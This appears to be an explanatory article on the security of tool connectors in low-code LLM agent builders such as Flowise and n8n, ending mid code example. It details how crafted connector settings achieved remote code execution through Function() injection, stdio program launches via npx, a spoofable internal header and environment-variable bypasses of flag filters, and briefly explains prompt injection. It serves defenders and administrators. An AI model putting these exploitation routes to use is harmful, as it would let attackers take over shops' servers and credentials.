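# Security risks of tool connectors in low-code platforms for LLM agents

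## How low-code platforms connect a language model to tools

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To look up an order or send an email, it needs other software to act for it, and developers call a model joined to such software an agent. Low-code platforms for agents, or agent builders, let people assemble one in a web browser by placing ready-made blocks on a canvas and connecting them with lines. Flowise, Langflow and n8n are well-known examples. In *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development*, Pattnayak and Bohra (2025) class Flowise as a visual flow builder and list calling an outside service, querying a database and sending an email as typical jobs for which an agent needs tools.

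A connector is the block that reaches an external tool. Some platforms may call it a plug-in, node or tool. It reads settings, sometimes starts programs, and holds the passwords and access keys for the systems it connects to, often on a server reachable from the public internet. If its designers leave out a security check, an outsider may be able to run code of their choice on that server over the network, which is known as remote code execution (RCE).

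### A support bot, from canvas to running server

An online shop might want a bot to read a customer's message, find the order in the shop's database and email the customer an answer. On the platform's canvas, an employee places a block that receives messages, an agent, a chat model, a database connector and an email connector. In n8n, the agent block is the AI Agent node. It needs a chat model and at least one tool, and according to n8n's *AI Agent* page, the agent decides which tools to call. The employee fills in each connector's settings, such as the address and login of the database or the shop's mail account.

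The model also needs a description of what each tool is for. Someone who makes a custom tool in Flowise supplies a name, a description of when to use it, an input schema (the list of values the model must provide, with their types) and a JavaScript function. Flowise's *Tools & MCP* guide explains that this function runs when the model picks the tool. The schema for the order lookup might contain a single field, the order number.

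Saving the drawing produces a file, the flow, which Flowise calls a chatflow and n8n calls a workflow. In n8n, the file is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and records the blocks, their settings and the links between them. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) point out in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* that the picture on the canvas omits some of this information. In their example, a flow that sorts Gmail messages, the interval between mailbox checks appears only in the file. Users can export these files and import them into other installations, so a user may import a stranger's flow with its settings already filled in.

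Now the bot is live, and a customer writes that order 4471 has not arrived. The server sends this message to the model together with the descriptions and schemas of the two tools. (For this step n8n uses the tool-calling interface of LangChain, a programming library for agents, according to n8n's *Tools Agent* page.) The model's output is a short structured text along these lines:

```json
{ "name": "find_order", "arguments": { "order_number": "4471" } }
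```

The text has no effect until the server acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The server looks up the connector with that name, logs in to the database with the shop's password, runs the query and passes the result to the model in a second call. The model then produces a request for the email tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body, and the server sends the email. In a third call, the model produces the closing text for the chat. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same loop, in which the application runs the code between the model's request and its final answer.

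The bot therefore affects the world only through code outside the model. The model influences which code runs and with what values, and the employee decides how much influence it has. An n8n user can type a fixed value into a tool's field or, as n8n's *How tools work* page describes, let the model fill it in. A customer's message might redirect an email if the model supplies the recipient, but it cannot if the shop ties the recipient to the address on the order. Flowise users can also place a custom tool as a fixed step that no model controls, and then they have to fill in every argument themselves.

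### Design time and run time

Design time is the period in which someone fills in a connector's settings on the canvas. Run time begins when messages arrive and the model chooses tools. The server stores the settings at design time and acts on them at run time, but some connectors require the server to do more than store settings at design time.

Flowise's Custom MCP connector, for example, links the agent to an outside program that offers tools. The employee picks which tools the agent may use from a menu called "Available Actions". To fill that menu, the server has to contact the program and request a list. In one of Flowise's own examples, the program comes as a package for Docker, software that runs programs in self-contained units. Refreshing the menu makes Docker download the package, if the machine doesn't already have it, and start it.

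The menu can also load without anyone pressing the refresh button. Obsidian Security, in *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)*, found that it loads as soon as the canvas displays an imported flow, before anyone saves or runs the flow. (A CVE identifier is the catalogue number of a published vulnerability.) A connector's settings can thus lead to code execution while the employee believes they are only looking at a diagram. Requests made by the canvas therefore need the same checks as requests made by the finished bot, and a review that follows only the customer's message through the system will miss the canvas's requests.

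### Who takes part, and what each may do

The table shows a sensible way to divide rights among the five parties involved in the support bot. The outside provider in the last row is a delivery company whose parcel-tracking tool the shop decides to add.

| Party | Should be able to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, who runs the server | Install and update the platform, create accounts, decide which connectors are available, hold the encryption key | Few technical limits apply, so few people should have the role |
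| Flow author, the employee who builds the bot | Edit the shop's flows and use the credentials assigned to them | Start arbitrary programs on the server, or read other teams' credentials |
| End user, the customer | Send messages and receive answers about their own orders | View or change settings, or reach other customers' orders |
| Model | Request the listed tools, with values that fit their schemas | Execute anything itself, or obtain passwords |
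| Outside tool provider, the delivery company | Answer the calls the server sends to it | Trigger the shop's other tools, or obtain the database login |

Two separate checks enforce such a division. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example when the flow author logs in to the canvas. Authorisation establishes whether that person may perform the requested action, such as editing a particular flow or using a particular database login. A platform can correctly identify an employee and still let them change settings they should not be able to change.

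Only the owner of an n8n installation can turn encryption key rotation on or off, according to n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* page. A flow author's rights are harder to define. Agent builders deliberately offer code blocks, and n8n's documentation lists its Custom Code Tool among three especially powerful tools. Anyone who can edit a flow containing such a block can write code for the server to execute. Whether this gives them full control of the machine depends on where the code runs and what else it can access.

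### Where the code runs and where the passwords are

The chat model usually runs on its provider's computers, and the platform exchanges text with it. Connector code runs on the platform's server, often in the same process as the platform. A connector may also start a separate program on that server or send a request to a service elsewhere, as a parcel-tracking tool would.

The location matters because a program normally inherits the rights of the process that started it. According to Obsidian Security, Flowise starts such programs without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code inside can reach. They run with the privileges of the Flowise process, which in container installations often runs as root, the account with full rights over the system inside the container. A sandbox around the support bot's order lookup would let it reach the order database but not the mail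 password, the platform's files or the rest of the shop's network.

n8n encrypts credentials in its database. A reply in the forum thread *How are credentials stored?* describes a fairly standard use of AES-256, a strong cipher, with the key in an environment variable or a configuration file. An installation may consist of several processes, and according to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* page, administrators should give the same key to every process that connects to the same database. Encryption protects the shop if a thief copies only the database. It helps much less against code that already runs with the platform's rights, because the platform must be able to decrypt the mail password every time the bot sends an email.

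An exported flow can expose an access token that its author typed directly into the connector's settings. In Flowise's guide, users store the token as a named variable and enter only the variable's name, which keeps the token out of the settings text.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, gives applications a common way to find and call external tools. Without a common standard, each platform would have to write its own connector for every outside service, and customers would have to wait for the ones they needed. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. According to Flowise's guide, Flowise is the host, and a connector such as Custom MCP contains a client that keeps a connection to one MCP server.

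The exchange works like the loop inside the support bot. The client asks the MCP server for a list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and input schemas, which the platform shows to the model. When the model picks the parcel-tracking tool, the client sends a call request with a tracking number, and the server returns the parcel's location. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page, requires MCP servers to validate every input and control access. Much of its guidance for the client-side application is weaker. A human "should" always be able to deny a call, and the application "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The protocol cannot enforce either recommendation, so the shop depends on the platform's developers and on the settings its employee chose.

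MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), messages mean the same on both. The transports differ in how they connect the two programs.

In the stdio transport, the client starts the MCP server as a program on its own machine. The two exchange one message per line through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client should also end the program by closing its input channel and restart it if it crashes. This design dates from MCP's first intended setting, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a single desktop application talking to a local process. On a personal computer, the person who chooses the program also owns the machine, but on a shared agent builder, the flow author chooses a program that runs on someone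 else's machine. Flowise's guide recommends stdio only for local use, but it cites the long installation time of MCP packages rather than security.

Streamable HTTP suits the delivery company better. The MCP server runs independently, can handle many clients, and has a single web address. Each client message is a separate web request, and the server replies with either one JSON object or a stream that can carry notifications, such as progress reports, before the final response. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page requires MCP servers to check which website a request comes from, when the request includes that information, so that a hostile web page cannot use a visitor's browser to reach a local MCP server. The page only recommends authentication.

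The person configuring a connector uses a stdio setting to name a program for the platform to start, or a Streamable HTTP setting to name an address for it to contact. A Streamable HTTP setting can still go wrong in several ways, but it does not by itself make the platform launch anything.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed its opening handshake and sessions in a revision released on 28 July 2026, so each request now carries all the information needed to process it. The revision also deprecated HTTP+SSE, an older web transport, and users have at least a year to move off it. Flowise's guide still recommends Streamable HTTP for stateful sessions and resumable connections, although the revised version of that transport supports neither.

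Two months earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol's spread had outpaced its security model. According to the NSA, many implementations omit authentication, and those that include it often do not support roles. The July revision tightens several steps of the authorisation process, which should help MCP servers that use that process but not those that perform no checks.

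### Following data through the bot

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where the receiving side has to check them. The support bot has several. The customer's message crosses one between the internet and the server, and an imported flow crosses another when it enters the canvas. The model's request to call a tool also crosses one, because the model writes that request after reading the customer's message, which the customer may have worded to manipulate it. This boundary is easy to forget because the shop chose the model itself.

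Auditors trace untrusted data from its source, where it enters a program, to its sink, the dangerous operation it reaches. In the order lookup, the source is the customer's message and the sink is the database query. This path is harmless as long as the server passes the order number to the database strictly as a value. If the connector's code instead inserts it into the text of the query, a customer can write something that changes what the query does. A second path, which doesn't involve the model, has a settings field on the canvas as its source and a function that starts programs as its sink.

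Some of these mistakes recur across products, and the CWE catalogue numbers them by type. If two agent builders had the same fault in their database connectors, each fault would have its own CVE identifier, but both would share a CWE number. The NSA lists four CWE numbers for the execution of attacker-supplied code in MCP systems, including CWE-78, for text that ends up in an operating-system command, and CWE-94, for text that ends up as program code. One of its examples is CVE-2025-49596, a fault in MCP-Inspector, which developers use to test their MCP servers. MCP-Inspector accepted input without verifying it, which allowed remote code execution until version 0.14.1 fixed the fault.

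### What flow authors assemble in practice

The support bot is a hypothetical example. Tang and colleagues studied real flows from n8n's public template library, where users share them for others to copy. They kept flows with at least one language-model component and at least two executable blocks, then removed duplicates, which left 6,003. A program read the flows' JSON files without running them. It sorted the blocks by function and distinguished links that pass data from one step to the next from links that attach a model, a tool or a memory to an agent. Of the 142,181 blocks in the files, 104,743 are executable, and most of the rest are annotations such as sticky notes.

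Only 23.27% of the flows run in a straight line from start to finish. The others branch, loop or consist of several parts. The most common arrangement, found in 27.11% of cases, has a logic block before the model and another after it. The researchers' logic category includes custom code as well as plain branching and merging, so this figure does not measure how often people write their own code. One of their case studies uses custom code to clean up a model's output. In a flow that tracks invoices, a Claude model extracts the amounts and due dates from scanned text. A code block then strips the formatting from the model's answer, finds the JSON inside it and tidies the numbers before anything reaches the company's records.

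Tools are common but not universal. The researchers counted 3,435 links that attach a tool to an agent and 2,916 that attach a tool to an MCP server built in n8n, where outside applications can call it. But the largest group among the 8,849 compositions of AI components, 3,285 or 37.12%, has only a chat model. A model with tools makes up 6.74%, a model with tools and memory 7.87%, and a model with tools and a parser, which forces the output into a fixed format, 4.75%.

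The most informative counts for security cover what happens after the model produces its output. The researchers followed the path from each model for up to six steps, looking for a block that acts on the outside world, such as one that sends an email or writes to a database.

| Path from the model to an outside action | Flows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through logic, parsing or validation | 2,509 | 41.80% |
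| Meets no such step and no human approval | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Passes through human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Model not traceable | 372 | 6.20% |

A rate of 2.78% is very low given MCP's advice that a human should always be able to deny a call, but the counting method affects this figure. A flow counts as having human approval if any of its paths does, even when other paths bypass the approval step, which raises the figure. The detector also accepts only explicit signs of an approval step, not loose words such as "review", which may lower it. It appears to follow the links between steps, so an email tool attached directly to an agent, as in the support bot, may not count as an outside action. The researchers checked 200 flows by hand and found that the detector had identified their structure correctly.

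A file also cannot show what a flow does when it runs. Tang and colleagues present their results as evidence of how flows are designed, and warn that their program may have missed calls to a model made through generic web requests. Public templates tend to be tutorials and demonstrations, and many production flows are private. A company that copies a template may well add an approval step before using it with customers, but it may also leave the template unchanged.

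## Connector settings that are run as code

When the shop's employee adds the delivery company's parcel-tracking tool through Flowise's Custom MCP connector, Flowise receives the tool's settings as a short text. The connector only needs to read this text, but before version 3.0.6 it could execute the text as JavaScript, so anyone able to submit settings could run their own code on the server.

### What counts as code injection

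Code injection is a flaw in which a program interprets data as code. MITRE's catalogue entry for this weakness, *CWE-94*, covers programs that build all or part of their code from input that an outsider can influence, and that fail to neutralise the parts of that input that could change what the code does.

One of MITRE's examples is a short Python script that asks for a list of numbers and adds them up. The programmer uses `eval()`, which executes text as code, because it is a convenient way to turn typed text such as "3, 4, 5" into a list. If a user types an instruction to delete files, Python executes that too. The repaired script splits the text at the commas and converts each piece to a whole number, and anything else produces an error message. Both scripts add up ordinary lists correctly, so testing with ordinary lists doesn't reveal the vulnerability.

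An attacker who controls a setting that starts a program chooses which program runs or what instructions that program receives, and the operating system runs it as a separate process. Injected code runs inside the platform's own process and doesn't need to start anything new, so a rule that stops a connector from launching programs would not stop code injection.

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The model may or may not comply, whereas a programming language's interpreter executes any valid instruction it receives. Prompt injection and code injection can also occur together. MITRE lists a known case in which the mathematics component of a language-model framework translated a user's input into a Python expression and executed it. In the Flowise flaw, the attacker's text goes straight to the connector's code without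 involving a model, and the published demonstrations don't refer to a saved flow.

### Following the settings text through Flowise

Kim SooHyun reported CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, according to SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution*. The GitHub advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces as *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025), traces the path of the settings text through Flowise version 3.0.5.

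The settings arrive as text in the `mcpServerConfig` field of a web request to `/api/v1/node-load-method/customMCP`, the address the canvas uses to fill the "Available Actions" menu. The request also specifies an operation, `listActions`. Three layers of server code pass the request to the connector, and SonicWall found that none of them checks the settings.

The connector then replaces each placeholder the flow author has written, such as `$vars.trackingToken`, with the variable's stored value. According to GCVE, the function that does this, `substituteVariablesInString`, applies no security filter. Flowise executed the resulting text, so someone who could edit only a variable might have been able to inject code into a colleague's settings.

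Next comes `convertToValidJSONString`. People often write settings more loosely than JSON allows, for example by leaving out quotation marks or adding a comma after the last item, and this function's job is to turn such text into valid JSON. It did so with this line:

```js
const jsObject = Function('return ' + inputString)()
```

The line joins the word `return` to the settings text and passes the result to `Function()`, which builds a JavaScript function from text. The empty parentheses at the end call that function immediately. If the text describes an ordinary settings object, the function returns it and the connector works as expected, but JavaScript will also run any instructions in the text. MDN's *Function() constructor*, a reference page for web developers, opens with a warning that JavaScript parses and executes whatever is passed to this constructor, and classes it as an "injection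 sink".

According to MDN, code built with `Function()` runs in the global scope, so unlike code run with `eval()`, it can't access the local variables of the function that created it. This gave Flowise very little protection. Flowise runs on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the global scope there includes an object representing the running process. Through that object, code can load built-in modules such as `child_process`, which starts programs, and `fs`, which reads and writes files. The injected code has the same permissions as Flowise.

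In his demonstration, Kim submitted text written as a settings object with a single field. In place of a value, the field contained a function that ran immediately, told the operating system to create a small marker file, and returned the number 1, so the result looked like a harmless object. In a second demonstration, the security company JFrog submitted only the instruction, without the object. Both worked because the server executes the text before it examines the result.

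`convertToValidJSONString` wrote its result as JSON text. In the older version of the code that JFrog examined, the connector then read this text with `JSON.parse`, JavaScript's strict standard JSON parser, but the attacker's code had already run by then. If the result wasn't usable as settings, the connector reported an invalid configuration, so an error message in a server's log doesn't show that an attack failed.

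### Why a JSON parser would refuse the same text

JSON borrows its notation from JavaScript but has no way to set a variable or call a function. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) states that the format "excludes assignment and invocation" and limits a value to a string, a number, true, false, null, an object or an array. A strict parser that finds a function call where it expects a value stops with an error because it has no rule for reading the call, so it doesn't have to recognise the call as dangerous.

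A strict parser would have stopped the two demonstrations at the first character or two that the grammar doesn't allow. But it would also have refused the loosely written settings that Flowise was meant to accept. JSON5 is a more lenient format that covers these. According to the JSON5 documentation in a Chromium code repository, it adds some JavaScript notation to JSON, and every JSON5 text is also valid JavaScript. The harmless examples in this table show where the three methods differ.

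| Settings text | Strict JSON parser | JSON5 parser | `Function()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"port": 8080}` | Accepts | Accepts | Returns the object |
| `{port: 8080,}` | Refuses | Accepts | Returns the object |
| `{"port": 8000 + 80}` | Refuses | Refuses | Does the sum, then returns the object |
| An object with a function call as its value | Refuses | Refuses | Runs the function |

The sum in the third row does no damage, but a program that can do the sum is already executing the settings.

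Bray warns against this shortcut. Because JSON looks like JavaScript, a programmer can read most JSON texts with `eval()`, but Bray says this is generally "an unacceptable security risk" because the text may contain executable code along with the data. The warning also applies to similar functions in other languages. The previous edition of the standard, from March 2014, described this risk less precisely, more than eleven years before Kim's report. The standard also allows parsers to accept extensions to JSON, so Flowise's developers could have used a lenient parser without executing anything.

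### Settings as an object and settings as a string

A normal request from the canvas did not necessarily reach the faulty line. OSV's *GHSA-hmgh-466j-fx4c* (2025), the advisory on JFrog's report in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes the relevant code, which has two paths. In its example, the canvas sent the settings as an object inside the request. The server had already parsed the whole request as JSON, so the object was plain data and the connector used it unchanged. If the settings arrived as a string, the connector had to parse them itself, and it called `convertToValidJSONString` to do so.

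Assaf Levkovich of JFrog discovered the flaw. The advisory shows the same request with the string "test" in place of the object, and traces that string to `Function()`. The sender of a request decides whether it contains an object or a string, though a tester who only clicked through the canvas might never have sent a string. Flowise's source code labels the value as a string, but only the compiler, which checks and translates the code before it runs, uses that label. The label has no effect when a request arrives.

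The object path avoided code injection, though an object could still name a program for the server to start.

According to OSV, Flowise's other code-execution features isolate code with the nodevm package, but `convertToValidJSONString` ran its input directly on the host. The advisory doesn't explain the omission. A likely reason is that nobody regarded the function as a code feature. Its name describes a conversion between text formats, so a developer listing the places where Flowise runs users' code could easily have missed it.

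The sandbox would have been a weaker remedy than a parser. MITRE recommends redesigning the program so that it doesn't have to generate code, and cautions that a sandbox protects the operating system but may leave the rest of the application exposed. OSV's *GHSA-wg86-r78f-74mp* (2026) also reports that code could escape the Nodevm sandbox. A custom tool needs some form of isolation because it has to run its author's code, but connector settings can be parsed without being run as code.

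### Two reports of one faulty line

JFrog published its finding on 14 August 2025 as CVE-2025-55346, and the GitHub advisory on Kim's report, CVE-2025-59528, followed about a month later. Both describe the same line of code. They differ slightly in their severity scores (9.8 for JFrog's report and 10.0 for Kim's) and in the following points.

| | CVE-2025-55346 | CVE-2025-59528 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Assaf Levkovich, JFrog | Kim SooHyun |
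| Weakness class | CWE-94 at first, later CWE-95 and CWE-627 | CWE-94 |
| Affected versions in the latest GitHub advisory | Up to 2.2.7-patch.1 | 3.0.5 only |
| Access used in the demonstration | A header marking the request as internal | An API token |
| Repaired version named in that advisory | None | 3.0.6 |

The weakness classes assigned in the two records are compatible. JFrog's original CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, uses CWE-94, the general class for code injection. The GitHub advisory of October 2025 uses CWE-95, which covers input that reaches a function such as `eval()`. MITRE lists CWE-95 as a narrower type of CWE-94. The advisory also uses CWE-627, for input that determines which variable a program looks up, but this fits less well because the attacker here supplies a whole expression. A database search for CWE-94 alone could miss the October advisory.

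The version ranges matter more to an administrator, because they differ between sources. JFrog's record covers all versions. The first GitHub advisory on JFrog's finding, which Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-55346 flowise* (2025) reproduces, covers versions up to 3.0.5, but the October advisory stops at 2.2.7-patch.1. The advisory on Kim's report lists only 3.0.5. Version 3.0.4 is therefore in neither of the two most recent ranges, and a scanner that relies on them would report neither flaw in an installation of that version.

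Other databases don't have this gap. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting flowise-components package* (2025) lists every version from 2.2.7-patch.1 up to but not including 3.0.6 as affected by CVE-2025-59528, and SonicWall gives the same range. The code supports this range, because the same line appears in JFrog's older sample and in version 3.0.5, and the developers are unlikely to have removed it in between and then put it back. Administrators should treat every version before 3.0.6 as affected.

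The demonstrations also differ in the credentials an attacker needs. Kim's request carried an API token, a secret string that identifies a program to a server. JFrog's request carried no token, password or login cookie, only the header. This probably reflects the server's version and configuration more than any difference in the flaw. JFrog's *Flowise JS injection remote code execution* (2025) states that whether an attacker needs to log in depends on the version of Flowise. According to Averlon's *CVE-2025-8943*, default installations before version 3.0.1 required no login unless an administrator set one up. Anyone who could reach such a server over the network could run code on it.

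Requiring a login reduces the number of possible attackers but does not fix the flaw. Scripts and other applications that call the bot often contain API tokens. Someone who copies a token should be able to do only what its owner intended, but in Flowise 3.0.5 they could use it to take over the server.

### The header that marked a request as internal

A header is a labelled line of information sent with a web request. Flowise's server used one to recognise requests from its own front end, the web page that contains the canvas. OSV's *GHSA-wvhq-wp8g-c7vq* (2026), an advisory that demonstrates a related flaw in version 3.0.8, shows this check. The server accepted requests to a list of open addresses without further checks. Requests with the internal header needed only a valid login session, and all other requests needed a valid API key.

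This design trusts the front end as if it were part of the server, although it runs in the user's browser, outside the server's trust boundary. Any program that can send a web request can add the same header, so the header doesn't prove that a request came from the front end. On an old installation without a login, the header alone was enough for JFrog's demonstration to work.

Version 3.0.8 also required a session, but it accepted any user's session. In the advisory's test, a logged-in user could create a new API key when the request included the header, but got an "Unauthorized Access" error when the same request left it out. The header also gave access to the addresses for stored credentials and custom functions. In the support bot's case, an employee with a minor account could have gained rights that the shop had reserved for its administrator.

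The advisory lists all versions before 3.0.13 as affected and describes every endpoint under `/api/v1` as reachable in this way, including the one that lists a connector's actions. On a server running 3.0.5, an ordinary account was therefore probably enough to exploit the code injection flaw, even without an API token. A safer check would ignore the header and look up the session account's permissions. The faulty line would still need to be fixed, because this check would admit flow authors, who have a legitimate reason to list a connector's actions.

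### The repair in version 3.0.6

The repair changed how the function reads the text. Miggo, which examined the code change, found that the developers had replaced the call to `Function()` with a JSON5 parser:

```js
// before 3.0.6
Function('return ' + inputString)()

// from 3.0.6
JSON5.parse(inputString)
```

The connector still accepts settings when flow authors leave out quotation marks or add an extra comma, but an attacker's function call now produces a syntax error. The US government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2025) also lists 3.0.6 as the patched version.

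Version 3.0.5 had already added a security fix and more validation for the Custom MCP connector, but the faulty line remained. The advisories describe the flaw as a lack of validation or filtering, which partly encourages this kind of fix. A filter would have to recognise every harmful expression that JavaScript allows, and MITRE warns that a search for malicious input is likely to miss at least one. The JSON5 parser can't execute any expression, so it doesn't need a list of harmful ones.

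The developers listed the change under the bug fixes of version 3.0.6 as "JSON5 Parsing", so an administrator skimming the list had little reason to think it closed a route to full control of the server. SonicWall reports that attackers have since exploited the flaw.

The new parser doesn't remove every risk in the settings text. If Flowise still fills in template variables before it parses the settings, a stored value that contains a quotation mark could end one field early and add another. The connector would act on the added field even though it is data rather than code. The internal header also still worked until version 3.0.13, whose advisory appeared in March 2026.

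The connector could also still start programs, and NVD records further flaws of that kind in versions before 3.1.2. `JSON5.parse` checks only that the settings are well formed, so it accepts valid JSON5 that names a harmful program.

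## Connector settings that start a program on the server

After Flowise began parsing connector settings safely, the settings could still name a program for Flowise to start on the server. An attacker who can write these settings can run a program without exploiting a parsing error, because MCP's stdio transport is designed to start the program named in the settings.

### What a stdio setting contains

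Suppose the delivery company offers its parcel-tracking tool as a program that the shop runs itself. The employee would enter settings like these in the Custom MCP connector:

```json
{
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["@example/parcel-tracker"],
  "env": { "TRACKING_TOKEN": "{{$vars.trackingToken}}" }
}
```

The `command` field names the program to start. Here it is npx, which downloads a package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, and runs it. The `args` field lists the program's arguments, in this case the package name. The `env` field sets environment variables, which are named values that a program can read when it starts. Here the field holds the shop's access token.

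All three fields affect what runs. If someone changes the package name, npx runs different software even though the `command` field stays the same. An environment variable can change where a program looks for its components or turn on an option that isn't on the command line.

The official software development kits (SDKs) for MCP do little between reading these fields and starting the program. In code reproduced by the security firm Cantina, the Python SDK looks up the program, combines the environment variables from the settings with a default set, and asks the operating system to create the process. If a variable appears in both, the value from the settings replaces the default. The TypeScript SDK follows the same model.

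In an ordinary command injection attack, a program runs a fixed command, such as one that resizes a picture, and the attacker hides a second command in the picture's file name. Code can prevent this by treating the file name strictly as data. That protection doesn't work for a stdio setting, because the data is the name of the program to run, and treating it strictly as data still lets an attacker choose the program.

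Stdio's designers had good reasons to have it start local programs. Many MCP tools need the files, code repositories or browser on the user's own machine, as Obsidian Security points out. A local program also needs no open network port or login. A platform that supports stdio can use the many tools developers have already written for their own computers, without turning each one into a web service.

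### CVE-2025-8943 and the missing login

Flowise added the Custom MCP connector on 6 March 2025. Anyone who could create or edit a flow could name any program in the connector's settings, and Flowise would run that program with the same permissions Flowise had.

JFrog published this flaw on 14 August 2025, the same day as the code injection flaw. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001380578* (2025) credits the discovery to Assaf Levkovich, who also found the code injection flaw. The advisory's demonstration sent a request to the address that fills the "Available Actions" menu. The request carried the settings as an object, so the faulty `Function()` line was not involved. The object named a standard utility that creates an empty file, and the server ran that utility.

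The CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, states that the connector "is designed to execute OS commands". It lists two weakness classes, missing authentication and missing authorisation, but none for command execution itself. The record describes Flowise's access model as minimal and without roles. Default installations before version 3.0.1 also had no login, so outsiders could start programs too.

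The record therefore lists only versions before 3.0.1 as affected. The login reduced the number of people who could exploit the flaw but did not fix it, though an administrator could easily conclude from the record that it had. JFrog's own advisory sets no upper version limit and warns that logged-in users can also run commands. GitHub's advisory on the same finding has a separate identifier, CVE-2025-71336, and cites version 3.0.6 among its references.

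That advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Flowise has unsandboxed remote code execution via Custom MCP*, also suggested that Flowise let only administrators configure the connector, switch it off by default, or run the programs in a sandbox. Each remedy would have limited who could start a program or what it could reach. Flowise instead put most of its effort into checking the settings.

### Why a list of permitted programs failed

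After the validation in version 3.0.5, Flowise introduced a fuller set of checks, which it switched on by default. Flowise's *Environment Variables*, the page on server configuration, describes four of them:

- The program must be `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` or `docker`.
- The arguments must not point to dangerous file paths or climb out of a folder.
- The text must not contain the symbols that a command shell uses to join commands together.
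- The settings must not change certain critical environment variables.

An allowlist is usually the stronger kind of filter because it blocks anything not listed. This one was weak because every entry on it exists to run code that someone else supplies. Node and Python run programs written in JavaScript and Python, npx fetches and runs software, and Docker fetches and runs packaged systems. Allowing these commands therefore barely restricts which code can run.

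Flowise couldn't remove these launchers without losing most of the connector's usefulness, because most MCP tools come as npm packages, Python packages or Docker images.

The ban on symbols that join commands had a similar gap. It stopped an attacker from adding a second command to a permitted one, but the attacker did not need a second command if the permitted one could fetch their package. Obsidian Security showed that npx would install and run an attacker's software from the npm registry, a code repository or another web address. It stressed that this was valid use of MCP and did not rely on a shell trick.

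OX Security, another security company, separately reported an npx option that runs a piece of text as a command. Both findings received the identifier CVE-2026-40933. The advisory appeared on 16 April 2026, and GCVE's *GHSA-C9GW-HVQQ-F33R* (2026) lists versions up to 3.0.13 as affected and 3.1.0 as the fixed version. An attacker needed an account, but according to the advisory, any user could add a new MCP server.

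### The flag checks and the ways around them

Obsidian Security had recommended that Flowise isolate the programs or disable stdio by default. Flowise instead added checks that blocked risky flags (options that change how a program behaves). For example, the checks refused the flag that makes npx install a package without asking and the flags that make a permitted program treat its arguments as code.

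Flowise's developers said they wanted to "limit what we know is bad" and keep features that users might depend on. This aim is reasonable, but the checks still broke some flows. The npx example in Flowise's own guide uses the flag that installs packages without asking, so the checks rejected settings that followed the guide.

They also left other routes open. Researchers published several more bypasses in 2026, all in versions before 3.1.3:

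| Kind of bypass | Why the check missed it | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
| A longer spelling of a blocked flag, or a Docker operation missing from the list | The list of forbidden options was incomplete | 3.1.2 |
| An environment variable with the same effect as a blocked flag | The check refused only four variable names | 3.1.3 |
| Environment variables that make Python start something else | The same four-name list | 3.1.3 |
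| A blocked variable name in different letter case, on Windows | The check distinguished upper from lower case, but Windows doesn't | 3.1.3 |
| Node started from the root folder of the file system | The checks didn't account for the folder in which the program starts | 3.1.3 |

The security company Rapid7 describes the flaws in the first row, which affect versions before 3.1.2. An attacker could exploit them with an account of any role, or with API access that included permission to view or update flows. The spelling gap may have closed before 3.1.2, because both spellings were blocked when 3.1.1 was tested for the advisory behind the second row.

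The bypass in the second row matters most because it defeated the flag checks without using a flag. Npm reads its options from environment variables as well as from the command, so an attacker could leave out the forbidden flag and set the equivalent variable. Corgea's *Flowise*, a copy of GitHub's advisory, calls the flag filter sound. The fault was in the check on environment variables, which blocked only four names. The advisory lists other variables that could redirect where npm installs packages or where Node and Python look for their components. It says that no list of forbidden names can be complete, and that a newly permitted program would bring its own dangerous variables.

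Obsidian Security found the same route in version 3.1.2, the latest at the time, and decided not to report it. It expected a report to lead to another filter and then another bypass, in an "endless cleanup cycle". The table partly supports that forecast. The decision also had a downside, because the company published a working example while the latest version was still vulnerable to it.

Someone else had reported the route by then. GitHub's advisory describes version 3.1.1 as current on 29 March 2026. More than two weeks later, the advisory for CVE-2026-40933 named 3.1.0 as the repaired version. NVD's *CVE-2026-69263 Detail* (2026), published on 4 August, names 3.1.3 as the repaired version. An administrator who relied on the April advisory could have run a version with a known bypass for months.

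The remaining rows come from VulnCheck, a company that issues CVE records. VulnCheck's *Flowise* covers the letter-case problem. The two routes through Python and Node share one record, which appears in OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026). VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Remote Code Execution via Custom MCP* credits them to the researcher alex-elttam. Both routes require an account and a server with stdio switched on.

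Sources disagree about whether an attacker must log in to use the environment-variable bypass. GitHub's advisory and *CVE-2026-69263* (Hatagale, 2026) both say that a default Flowise installation has no authentication, so an outsider could use the bypass. The record for CVE-2025-8943 limits that default to versions before 3.0.1, and Obsidian Security had to create an account when it installed 3.1.2. NVD's entry also assumes an attacker with low privileges. On a recent installation, then, the attacker would normally need an account. However, Hatagale's example sends the settings inside a chat request, in a field that overrides an existing flow's settings. If a server accepted such overrides from the public, a customer could supply them too.

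### What current releases do

Version 3.1.3 reversed the logic of the variable check. Hatagale reports that the developers removed the list of forbidden names and introduced a list of permitted ones, which the administrator sets. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

```js
// before 3.1.3: refuse these names, pass on all others
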